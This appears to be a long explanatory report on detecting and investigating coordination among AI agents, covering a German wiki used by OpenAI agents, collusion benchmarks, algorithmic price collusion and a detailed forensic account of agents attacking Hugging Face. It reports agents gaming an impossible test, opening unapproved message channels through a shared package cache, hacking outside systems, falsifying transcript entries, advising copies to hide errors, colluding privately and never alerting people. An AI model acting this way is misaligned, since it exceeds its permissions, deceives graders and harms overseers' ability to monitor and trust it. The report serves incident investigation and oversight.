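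The wiki's logs contain some evidence of when OpenAI knew about the agents. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared in them on 21 June, the day before the activity stopped. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers inferred that OpenAI employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. The timing supports this, but a record of visits can't show what the visitors understood or did.

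Nolan also reports that the European Commission received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. The EU AI Act gives providers of certain powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe ones. If the incident counts as serious, that date determines whether OpenAI reported it on time.

On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six other cases. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI svela 6 casi di agenti AI fuori dalle regole* summarises them. In one case, separate training runs exchanged messages through an internal code repository. In another, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol used their task summaries to leave instructions for future copies, including advice to hide errors. Both are shared-state interactions. OpenAI presented the six as extreme examples, so they don't indicate how common such behaviour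 is.

By then, volunteers were finding similar posts elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the Nightingale researchers had added ten websites to their report. A separate group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most of these finds were small, and nobody had linked most of the sites to a company. The DseWiki data therefore cover only part of what the agents wrote.

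### Murtuza's statistical test

Murtuza tried to measure how much the agents had coordinated, using data the Nightingale researchers had published. The study, a single-author preprint from October 2026, is at least as useful for its account of failed analyses as for its results. The data contain 14,591 revisions (saved versions of pages) under 3,103 agent names, though the number of agents may differ.

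Murtuza paired any two revisions of the same page made within 24 hours, then used a permutation test to check whether more of these pairs came from two different agents than chance would predict. In the first attempt, all 2,286,667 pairs came from different agents, and p was about 0.0005, the lowest value that 2,000 shuffles can give.

This result came from a mistake, though it looked like very strong evidence of coordination. Before the test began, the software had used the agents' names to discard every pair by a single agent, so all the remaining pairs were by different agents, whatever the agents had done. Murtuza discovered this only after noticing that the number of pairs by different agents equaled the total.

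Such a test gives a p-value that is too low. Suppose two agents edit a page in the order A A B B A A B B. Only three of the seven pairs of neighbouring edits are by different agents, fewer than the average of four for random orders. Of the 70 possible orders, 62 have at least three such pairs, so a correct test gives p = 62/70, or 0.89. If the analyst first discards the four pairs by a single agent, all three remaining pairs are by different agents. Only 16 of the 70 orders have different agents in all three of those positions, so p falls to 0.23. With thousands of pairs, almost no shuffle has different agents in every remaining position, and p falls to its minimum.

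In the corrected test, Murtuza formed the pairs without using the names. The main version covered 606 agents with at least five edits each and excluded eight busy general pages, such as the front page. Different agents had made 24,052 of the 27,162 pairs, or 88.6%. This share was lower than in the shuffled records (p ≈ 0.001). The test therefore found significant clustering by the same agent but did not find coordination between agents. The direction was the same when Murtuza included every agent or set the minimum at three or ten edits.

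Murtuza used a two-sided test, which detects results that are unusually high or unusually low. A one-sided test for an excess of pairs by different agents would have missed the clustering.

Busy pages, like any popular resource, produce many chance matches. Adding the eight busy pages back raised the total from 27,162 pairs to 556,513. But agents also communicated heavily and fought the moderator on the front page, so Murtuza excluded these pages only from the analyses they would distort.

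### Search terms and failed joins

Murtuza also searched the text for communication. A first search for ordinary English words such as "message", "reply" and "contact" found 33 revisions. Adding the front page back to the data left the number at 33, even though that page contained many of the agents' best-known messages. Murtuza then read a sample of the text to see which words the agents used. They wrote "relay", "cohort" and "confirmed", numbered the rounds of questions, and signed their posts. A search based on this vocabulary found 4,320 revisions, or 31.6% of those analysed.

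Murtuza checked the new search by sampling 132 of the revisions it had flagged. Each contained at least one of the more reliable terms, so the weaker terms, such as names after an "@" sign, had not produced all the matches. But an agent could also write one of the more reliable terms, such as "confirmed", in notes for itself. A labelled sample that included unflagged posts would have been a stronger check.

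Other errors arose when Murtuza joined the file of the moderator's deletions to the file of the agents' revisions. At first, none of the 5,217 deletions matched a page, because the page titles included the wiki's name in only one file. After the correction, 3,969 matched. A separate fault silently discarded valid timestamps that were in a slightly different format from the rest.

A search for deleted pages that agents had recreated also returned zero. The software looked for an event type called "recreate", which the data did not contain. A different column linked 67 recreations to the deletions they followed, and Murtuza could match 62 of them to a specific revision. They involved 53 agent names. In each of these errors, the software ran normally and returned a plausible number. An analyst who gets zero should look at a few rows from each file before concluding that nothing happened.

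With the deletions matched, Murtuza compared each page's activity in the week before a deletion with the week after. Activity fell by an average of about 0.6 revisions, with an extremely low p-value. Murtuza interprets this as the deletions discouraging further edits. But a page created in the week before its deletion always has at least one revision in that week and may have none afterward. Agents also moved some material to new pages and almost completely stopped editing on 22 June. Activity would probably have fallen even if the deletions had discouraged nobody.

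### Why an aggregate test can miss coordination

The corrected test measures only whether different agents edit the same page close together. Agents can coordinate in several ways without raising that number, so the test's result can seem to contradict the posts, in which agents plainly share answers.

An agent can read an answer on a wiki page and submit it without editing the page. The wiki's revision history then contains the post that offered the answer but no evidence that anyone used it. Detecting that use requires a record of reads or the agents' own logs.

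Long editing sessions can also hide an exchange. Suppose agent A makes ten edits to a page, then agent B reads them and makes ten edits that build on A's work. Only one of the 19 pairs of consecutive edits involves both agents, whereas shuffling the names would give an average of ten. The test would show strong clustering by the same agent, even if B wrote "thanks, using your answer" in its first edit.

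The result also had very little room to rise above chance. If 606 agents had each made the same number of edits, two edits chosen at random would be by different agents 99.8% of the time. Coordination could hardly have raised that share, while any agent that edited a page twice in a row would have lowered it. Some agents made more edits than others, but Murtuza acknowledges that a simple test of pairs has limited power with so many agents.

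A more specific test would look for answers that pass from one agent to another. Shared unusual mistakes are better evidence of this than shared correct answers, because two agents can find the same fact separately. If one agent posts a population of 48,217 when the true figure is 42,817, and another later submits 48,217, the second agent probably copied it. The analyst would still need to check whether both agents had used the same faulty web page.

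### Colosseum

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured collusion in messages separately from collusion in outcomes. Colosseum, first released in February 2026, is a set of simulated tasks in which agents are supposed to cooperate on transferring patients between hospitals, assigning software work and scheduling meetings. The agents discuss the task over several rounds and then act. Each agent receives a reward, and the group's goal is to maximize the total.

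To measure outcomes, Nakamura and colleagues calculate each agent's regret, which is the reward it missed by not choosing its best action:

$$\delta_i = \max_{x} r_i(x) - r_i$$

Here r_i is the reward agent i received, and r_i(x) is the reward it would have received for action x if all the other agents had still acted as they did. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. If two suspected colluders each have a regret of 1 point and the other agents have an average regret of 3 points, the coalition advantage is 2.

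Nakamura and colleagues use a language model to score the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and they average the scores over three versions of the model's instructions.

In the main experiment, two agents had a private channel, while in the control group all agents used one public channel. The two agents had only their normal cooperative instructions in one version, and were told to maximise their combined reward in the other.

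| Change from the control group | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Message score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models show some tendency to collude without being told to. The count of 11 models is weak evidence for this on its own, because any increase counted, however small. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 11 or more of 19 models would show an increase about 32% of the time. For 15 or more, the chance is about 1%, so the effect of the instruction is much clearer. A private channel also gives two agents more room to plan, and the experiment can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy.

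Messages and outcomes were only weakly related across models. Sometimes agents planned to collude but then acted cooperatively, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". The agents may coordinate badly or have no action that would carry out the plan. In the hospital task, groups of department agents often failed for this reason, while groups that included the agent in charge of supplies were more successful.

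Outcomes can also favour a pair whose messages look harmless. In one private exchange, an agent claimed a high-priority task that suited it and suggested that its partner take another to avoid duplicating work. Dividing up the best tasks privately can leave worse ones for the other agents, even though a reviewer would see ordinary teamwork. Even reading every message may not be enough, since a 2026 experiment found that monitors with the full conversation often missed agents recognising each other as partners.

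An auditor also needs more than one measure of outcomes. In the hospital task, groups that included the supplies agent could pursue their own reward while the whole system's regret stayed at its normal level of 0.04 to 0.09, so an auditor who checked only system-wide regret would have missed them. When the researchers told such groups to sabotage the task even at their own expense, the system's regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3, but a search only for agents that gained an advantage could have missed the sabotage.

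Colosseum also tests how errors spread. Several agents repeatedly made the false claim that a colleague was away all week and could not attend meetings. Other agents' belief in the claim typically rose in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, but the quality of the schedules changed less. An analyst who checked only the final schedules could therefore underestimate how far the claim had spread. In further tests, monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims both significantly reduced collusion.

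These measurements require knowing the goal, the possible actions and the suspected colluders in advance. Someone investigating a real incident may know none of these, and testing every pair of agents would produce many false matches. The tasks also involve only a single round of decisions, so they can't reveal collusion that develops over weeks of repeated dealings.

### Collusion without messages

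Pricing agents can learn to collude even when they have no means of communicating. Murtuza cites experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which separate pricing programs did so by trial and error. Message records would be empty in such a case, so an analyst can test only the outcomes.

A simple market shows why this can happen. Two sellers' agents each charge $10 or $8 a day for the same product. The table gives one agent's daily profit:

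| | Rival charges $10 | Rival charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent charges $10 | $50 | $10 |
| Agent charges $8 | $80 | $30 |

On any single day, the agent earns more by charging $8, whatever its rival charges. But suppose the rival reacts to a cut by also charging $8 for the next two days. If the agent cuts its price and keeps it low, it earns $80 + $30 + $30 = $140 over three days, compared with $150 if both stay at $10. An agent that learns from its long-term profit can discover that cutting its price lowers that profit, and its rival can learn the same. Customers then pay the higher price even though neither agent has proposed anything.

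Matched prices alone don't prove collusion, because they have several innocent explanations:

| Explanation | Example | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Shared costs | Every seller passes on a rise in the wholesale price | Prices after subtracting costs |
| Shared demand | Prices rise before each school year | The same weeks in earlier years |
| Competition | Sellers match each other's cuts until little profit remains | How far prices are above cost |
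| Shared software | Sellers use the same model, instructions and data | Sellers that use different software |

Suppose two sellers both raise the price of a printer from $130 to $150. If the wholesale price rose from $100 to $120 at the same time, each seller still makes $30 per printer, and the higher shared cost explains the increase. If the wholesale price stayed at $100, each seller's profit per printer rose from $30 to $50, and the analyst has to look for another explanation. An alert based only on the correlation between the sellers' prices would treat both cases the same way.

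Agents that run copies of the same model may all learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers. Customers then lose as much as they would from deliberate collusion, so a marketplace operator may want to act on the prices even if it finds no contact between the agents.

An operator can learn more from what happens after one seller cuts its price. If the others match the cut and prices stay low, the sellers are probably competing. If the others cut sharply for a few days and everyone then returns to the old high price, this looks more like punishment for the cut. In a test copy of the market, the operator can make one agent lower its price and watch how the others respond. In a live market, the operator has to search the records for cuts that sellers made for unrelated reasons, such as clearing old stock, and check whether the others responded the same way each time.

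## Investigating an incident from the records

A test can show that a group of agents probably colluded, but investigators still have to find out what happened, in what order and why. The most detailed public investigation of this kind covers the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the three investigators found during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

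### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret value called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

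OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same package store. On 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 found that it could create folders in the store's cache and that other agents could read the folder names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

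Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags, but they expected the scoring software to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

### The order of work

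An investigation of this kind has nine steps:

1. Preserve the data.
2. Find the channels the agents used.
3. Select the transcripts.
4. Link each message to its writer and readers.
5. Rebuild the timeline.
6. Measure coverage.
7. Read the transcripts.
8. Attribute the failure.
9. Report the results.

The investigator should first decide which questions to answer. Wijk and colleagues agreed on seven with OpenAI. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

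Investigators may need to repeat some steps. Wijk and colleagues planned a single two-day visit, but when they measured coverage, they found they had only a minority of the relevant transcripts. They returned twice, and the larger set of transcripts changed their findings.

### Preserving the data

Repairing a system can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Agents used the package store to exchange messages in June, and their traffic caused an outage on 4 July. Two days later, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the earlier messages. OpenAI had good reason to act quickly, but an organisation in this position should save a copy of the old system before replacing it.

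OpenAI copied the July messages on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the store, so they could have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI made the copy. Wijk and colleagues found only failed attempts to do this in the transcripts, but they had no transcripts from those last days.

The model is also evidence. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept the investigators from querying the model or testing how it behaved under different instructions.

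Investigators should also keep unfinished runs. Dubois and colleagues list removing incomplete runs as one way to prepare logs for analysis, and they do so in their own example, which checks whether a test worked properly. In the Hugging Face incident, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. Removing unfinished runs could have removed all 11 agents that the analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack, because they were among those that stopped.

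### Finding the channels

The copied part of the cache contained about 20 million files and folders. Agents began their messages with "zz", probably because their tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages at the top. About 1.2 million entries started this way. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to fit into folder names. One set of rules for sorting the entries joined 1,048,169 fragments into 5,855 files, about 179 per file. An analyst who counted every entry as a message would have overstated the number of messages and files about 17 times.

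The investigators also had to check that the other 18.8 million entries weren't messages. They examined a sample with an OpenAI researcher and found no deliberate communication, although most of the entries came from attempts to cheat.

The agents also used other channels. Five hours before PHASEONE10841 posted its first message, other agents had started a board elsewhere in the package store. Some agents wrote messages in the descriptive fields attached to stored files, and others exchanged files through outside services. Wijk and colleagues found the messages in the descriptive fields while searching for deleted messages, after a search for other channels had missed them. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the package store. The investigators considered this plausible but did not check it carefully.

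### Selecting the transcripts

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This kind of search depends on already knowing what the agents did. It can miss an agent that organised others without interacting with Hugging Face.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for the address of the main board followed by "zz". The search found 1,196 transcripts: 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. With the earlier set, which partly overlapped with this one, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in total.

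An agent can describe a plan in many ways, but to use the board it normally has to give the exact address. Searching for the address therefore works better than searching for words such as "attack" or "message". Other investigators can also repeat the same search.

The rule still leaves out agents that communicated only through other channels, and it provides no comparison group because it also leaves out agents that never found the board. Wijk and colleagues report that more than 90% of 533 agents already active on the board soon joined the attack, but this doesn't show how likely the average ExploitGym agent was to join. Adding a random sample of transcripts from agents that never used the board would help show whether they faced the same problems and what they did instead.

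### Linking messages to writers and readers

A folder's name doesn't prove who created the folder. Agents chose the names they signed with, and only 19 agents published keys that let others check their signatures. They published the keys on the morning of 13 July, when the attack was almost over, and by the end of that day they had signed 429 messages.

The investigators therefore looked in the transcripts for the command that had written each message, and for the agents that had later read it and responded. They looked for readers because an unread message can't have influenced any agent. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work directly or indirectly from one coordinator, PHASEONE[big]. OpenAI redacted the last part of its name.

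Doing this for every message was impractical, so for most of their analysis the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol list the most important messages written and read in each stretch of transcript, then matched the written messages with the read ones. This produced about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, more than the board contained. Some were duplicates, and many were probably messages that agents had tried to post but couldn't, for example because they were too long. An investigator therefore needs both the transcripts, which include failed attempts to post, and the board, which shows what was actually posted.

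Messages are also easy to misread without their context. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent.

### Rebuilding the timeline

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Sometimes an agent saw the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and spread the steps between them evenly:

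$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

Here t_a and t_b are the known times of steps a and b, and t_k is the estimated time of step k between them. If step 100 happened at 12:00 and step 120 at 12:10, the estimate for step 105 is 12:02:30. The method assumes that every step takes equally long. If the agent spent eight of the ten minutes between steps 100 and 101, step 105 really happened at about 12:08:25.

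To check the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from the others, and compared the two. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. These tests make the method look better than it is, because known times are usually close together and the largest errors occur where they are far apart.

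The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. For ten of them, the agent had seen the time, and the investigators' times were accurate to within a few seconds. The investigators had estimated the other ten times, and these were accurate to within a few minutes. This check was independent but small. Even if the ten estimates were a random sample, their accuracy would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of all such estimates were badly wrong.

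The resulting timeline is reliable enough for the main events, which were hours apart. All times are in UTC:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July, 21:00 | The first transcripts in the set begin |
| 8 July, 23:00 | PHASEONE10841 establishes the main board |
| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details on the internet and posts them |
| 11 July, 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server |
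| 11 July, 16:00 | Another agent gains the ability to run its own programs there |
| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents stop at once |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |

When events are only minutes apart, links between messages are better evidence of their order than estimated times. If one agent used a method after reading another's post about it, the post came first, even if the estimated times suggest otherwise. Several agents developed the same technique separately, with no messages linking them, and Wijk and colleagues could not be sure which agent was first.

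When an agent's computing environment reset, the agent returned to an earlier state and its transcript lost the steps in between, but any messages it had posted remained on the board. One agent later found messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. The investigators estimate that resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

### Measuring coverage

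Wijk and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board and had an AI analyst search all the transcripts for the action that wrote each one:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

Most of the missing actions came after the end of a transcript or during a period that a reset had erased. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to almost 100% for the first figure, and from about 86% to 97% for the second.

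This check uses one record to find gaps in another, like comparing a deployer's log with a tool provider's. It can't detect messages missing from the board. If the board held 95% of the messages sent through the package store, and the transcripts contain 93% of the board's messages, about 88% of the messages sent through the store appear in both records. Counting messages that agents exchanged elsewhere would lower this share further.

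The same test had shown how incomplete the first 285 transcripts were. In the earlier sample, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three. OpenAI later traced six. In a larger test, OpenAI traced 25% of about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, which led to an estimate that the 285 transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Without this check, the investigators would have had little reason to suspect how much was missing. They didn't learn that agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts until they had the fuller set, after two visits.

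### Reading the transcripts

Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts by hand before using any automated method. An investigator can sample at random, but should also pick long and short runs, runs that ended in errors, and runs that succeeded suspiciously fast. Rare but important cases need a higher sampling rate. For a specific event, reading about five turns on either side can be more useful than reading the whole transcript.

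Searching for particular words is a poor way to find behaviour. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, agents did unexpectedly badly on a hacking test, and a few transcripts showed that some had refused to continue. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed others that were worded differently. Investigators can instead describe the behaviour to a language model and have it read the transcripts, provided that people check the results.

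Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on this method because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or helping other agents without an obvious benefit. The model explained what was happening in each passage it found and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other AI analysts read the highest-rated passages and some chosen at random, then wrote summaries. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and the AI analysts wrote more than a thousand pages.

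These analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended on the wording of the question. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser searches gave a figure of around 50%.

The AI analysts also often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved the change.

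The analysts might also have misled the investigators deliberately. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that was analysing them. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have detected any. An investigator can reduce this risk by having a model from another company also read the transcripts, and by adding transcripts with known misconduct to see whether the analysts report it. Even with both precautions, the investigator still needs to read a random sample by hand.

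### Falsified entries

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that misrepresented what the agent had done. The agents wrote that they were trying to fool the scoring software they expected to read their transcripts, and the investigators found no agent that wrote of trying to fool people. The false entries they found were small tests and easy to recognise.

The true number is probably higher, because the search missed at least one agent that the investigators already knew had falsified an entry, and a more skilful falsification would be harder to spot. Wijk and colleagues argue that large undetected falsifications are unlikely, because they would expect to see some attempts of intermediate skill and found none. Agents also tried to change or delete earlier entries, apparently without success.

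A hash chain would not have helped, because the entries were already false when the software stored them. An investigator should instead compare important entries with a record made outside the agent's environment, such as the log of the server that received a request. If the two disagree, the investigator shouldn't rely on the transcript alone to decide what happened.

### What the records established

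The evidence is much stronger for some findings than for others:

| Subject | Well supported | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | About 1,200 agents used a channel that OpenAI had not approved | How much they exchanged through other channels |
| Participation | Hundreds of agents joined the attack | The exact number, because an AI classifier did the counting and some agents may have helped only briefly |
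| Motive | Many agents wrote that they wanted information about the scoring | Whether the reasoning they wrote down explains all of their behaviour |
| Awareness | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task | How many did so |
| Teamwork | Agents divided up work and ran experiments for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks | How far the teamwork helped them, since they never reached their main goal |
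| Concealment | Some agents falsified entries in their transcripts | Whether better falsifications went unnoticed |
| End of the attack | Many agents stopped at once on 12 July | What stopped them |

OpenAI also controlled much of the evidence. It chose the dates, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. It said it had not altered the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. The investigators took no payment apart from the computing credits. They acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

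### Finding the decisive error

Failure attribution requires a rule for deciding which mistake caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal one. Let τ be a complete run in which the agents act one at a time, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose that agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace the mistake with a correct action, leave everything before it unchanged, and adjust the later steps to follow from the correction. Call the new run τ^(i,t). The mistake is a decisive error if

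$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

In other words, the original run failed, and correcting this one mistake would have made it succeed. If several mistakes pass the test, the earliest counts as the cause:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,\in\,C(\tau)} t$$

Here C(τ) is the set of all decisive errors in the run, and i\* and t\* are the responsible agent and the step.

The definition depends heavily on what counts as a mistake, so the same log can lead to different findings. In the case of the overspent budget, the run fails when orders exceed $10,000. If the company expects agents to reserve money before ordering, the purchasing agent made the earliest decisive error at 10:02, when it ordered printers without a reservation. If the company expects agents only to check the balance again just before ordering, the purchasing agent made no mistake that mattered, because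 its balance was still correct. In that case, the budgeting agent made the earliest decisive error, at 10:03.

How freely the later steps can change also matters. If the corrected run lets every agent act perfectly from step t onwards, correcting even a trivial mistake could turn a failure into a success. An investigator should therefore change later steps only where they depended on the mistake.

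### How accurately models find the error

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work. Their test set, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until they agreed.

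The researchers compared three ways of using a model to find the error in a log. The model could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stop at the first decisive mistake it identified, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. Reading the whole log at once was best for finding the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step was best for finding the exact step, at 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing.

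Long logs were much harder, and in runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step. But on the set's longer runs, the method that read the whole log at once came within five steps of the labelled error 43% of the time, which could still save a person a lot of reading.

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reorganises the log before looking for the error. A model first turns the log into a graph whose nodes each cover one piece of an agent's work, including what the agent received and produced. A link joins two nodes when the later one took something from the earlier one that contributed to the failure. A second stage checks the graph against the log. The model then works backwards along the links from a suspicious node, moving the blame to an earlier node only if it can confirm in the original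 log that the problem came from there.

With Claude Opus 5, this raised accuracy in finding the step from 46.4% to 55.2%. The two percentages are comparable, because they come from the same model and the same runs. Neither is directly comparable with the 14.2% from 2025, which averages over both parts of Who&When and over tests with and without the correct answer to the agents' task. One part contains teams that software assembled automatically, whose runs have at most ten steps. The other comes from Magentic-One, a system that people designed, and its runs are much longer. The fairer comparisons, all without the correct answer, are:

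| Part of Who&When | Best of Zhang and colleagues' three methods, with GPT-4o | Whole log at once, with Opus 5 | Influence graph, with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically assembled teams | 16.6% | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Magentic-One | 8.8% | 22.4% | 29.3% |

Either a better model or a better method can greatly improve on Zhang and colleagues' results. On the automatically assembled teams, GPT-4o found the step in 13.5% of runs when it read the whole log at once, and Opus 5 found it in 46.4%. Bakish and colleagues also list A2P, a 2025 method that prompts the model to reason back from a failure to its likely cause. With A2P, GPT-4o reached 47.5% on the automatically assembled teams, so changing the method alone raised accuracy about as much as changing the model did. It reached 29.3% on Magentic-One. Some of the newer models' gain may also come from training on parts of Who&When, which has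 been public since 2025.

With Opus 5, the graph itself made a modest difference, raising the number of correct steps from 58 to 69 out of 125. For the older Claude Sonnet 4, the same method raised accuracy from 20.6% to 54.0%, which is much harder to explain by chance. Most of Sonnet 4's gain came when Bakish and colleagues grouped each agent's consecutive steps together, which raised accuracy to 48.4%. This grouping is probably worth trying first when a model reads logs, because it takes little work and loses no information.

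Even the best method is wrong about seven times in ten on the longer runs. The Hugging Face transcripts were far longer than those runs, and more than a thousand agents were acting at once. These methods can suggest where an investigator should look, but they can't establish blame, and Bakish and colleagues warn against treating their results as definitive.

### Failures without a single cause

Kim and colleagues (2026) object in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have no single correct attribution. Their test set, MP-Bench, contains 289 runs from 121 configurations of multi-agent systems. It uses the same two kinds of system as Who&When and tasks from the same sources, but labels the failures differently. Three experts each marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. Their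 views of the failure differed in up to about 60% of cases.

Many disagreements came from different ideas of a good strategy. If one expert thinks the agents should have searched the web first, and another thinks it was fine to start by writing code, they will put the error at different steps. In and colleagues keep all the answers and rank the steps by the share of experts who marked them, so a step that all three marked is the first candidate for repair.

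They argue that Who&When understates models' ability because it marks a reasonable answer as wrong if it differs from the single label. When they asked models for several answers, the answers covered many of the experts' different views. This is a good reason to distrust small score differences on Who&When. But disagreement among experts doesn't make every answer reasonable, and some of the disagreement may come from mistakes in reading long logs.

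The Hugging Face incident shows another difficulty with looking for one decisive error. Correcting PHASEONE10841's first message would probably not have kept the agents apart, because others had started a board five hours earlier. When several agents could each have caused the same outcome, correcting only one of them would not prevent it. There may then be no decisive error, even though the agents clearly caused the harm.

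The definition also covers only the agents' actions. A package store that let agents see each other's activity and a test full of impossible tasks both contributed to the incident, but neither is a step in a transcript. OpenAI could have changed either one, but correcting a single agent would have left more than a thousand others in the same situation.

To assign responsibility, it is therefore better to list the main contributing steps and conditions than to name one agent. For each, the investigator should give the evidence, the standard that the agent or organisation failed to meet, and the share of reviewers who agree. In the budget case, listing both agents' orders and the missing reservation rule would be more useful than blaming the budgeting agent. The person accountable for the loss might be whoever decided to let two agents spend from one budget without such a rule.

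### What an incident report should contain

Readers of an incident report usually can't see the logs, so the report has to carry over enough to let them judge its conclusions:

| Item from the investigation | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The period and the questions covered | To see what nobody looked into |
| Models, versions and instructions | To check whether other systems could behave the same way |
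| Channels searched, and how the investigators found them | To judge where further messages might be |
| The exact rule for selecting transcripts | To repeat the selection on other data |
| Counts with their units | To avoid comparing entries, messages and files |
| The source of the times and their likely error | To know which events have a certain order |
| Coverage and how the investigators measured it | To know how much could be missing |
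| Known gaps and falsified entries | To decide which findings need other evidence |
| Who analysed the data, including AI models | To consider mistakes and conflicts of interest |
| Who could remove information | To judge how independent the report is |

Details that would help someone repeat an attack belong in a restricted version. The public version should state what kind of information is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. Wijk and colleagues did this at the top of their report, and they marked paraphrases so that readers could tell them from the agents' own words.

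METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents in July 2026, before this investigation began. It includes three questions that the agreement with OpenAI left out: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. Investigators can't answer any of these from a single incident's logs. They need comparable reports on many incidents for the first, experiments for the second, and training records for the third.

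A shared registry could help with the first topic if its entries used the same units and gave each incident one identifier. Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside investigators each published an account of the July attack, so a registry that counted reports would count three attacks. The shared registry should also link incidents that may have a common origin. For example, OpenAI's researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been creating improvised message boards since at least May, when agents began posting on DseWiki.

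Agents could also file reports themselves, since they are often the first to notice that something is wrong. But a search of about 1,300 of the Hugging Face transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a person, and none in which it did so. It is unclear whether the agents would have behaved differently with clear instructions to report and an easy way to do it.

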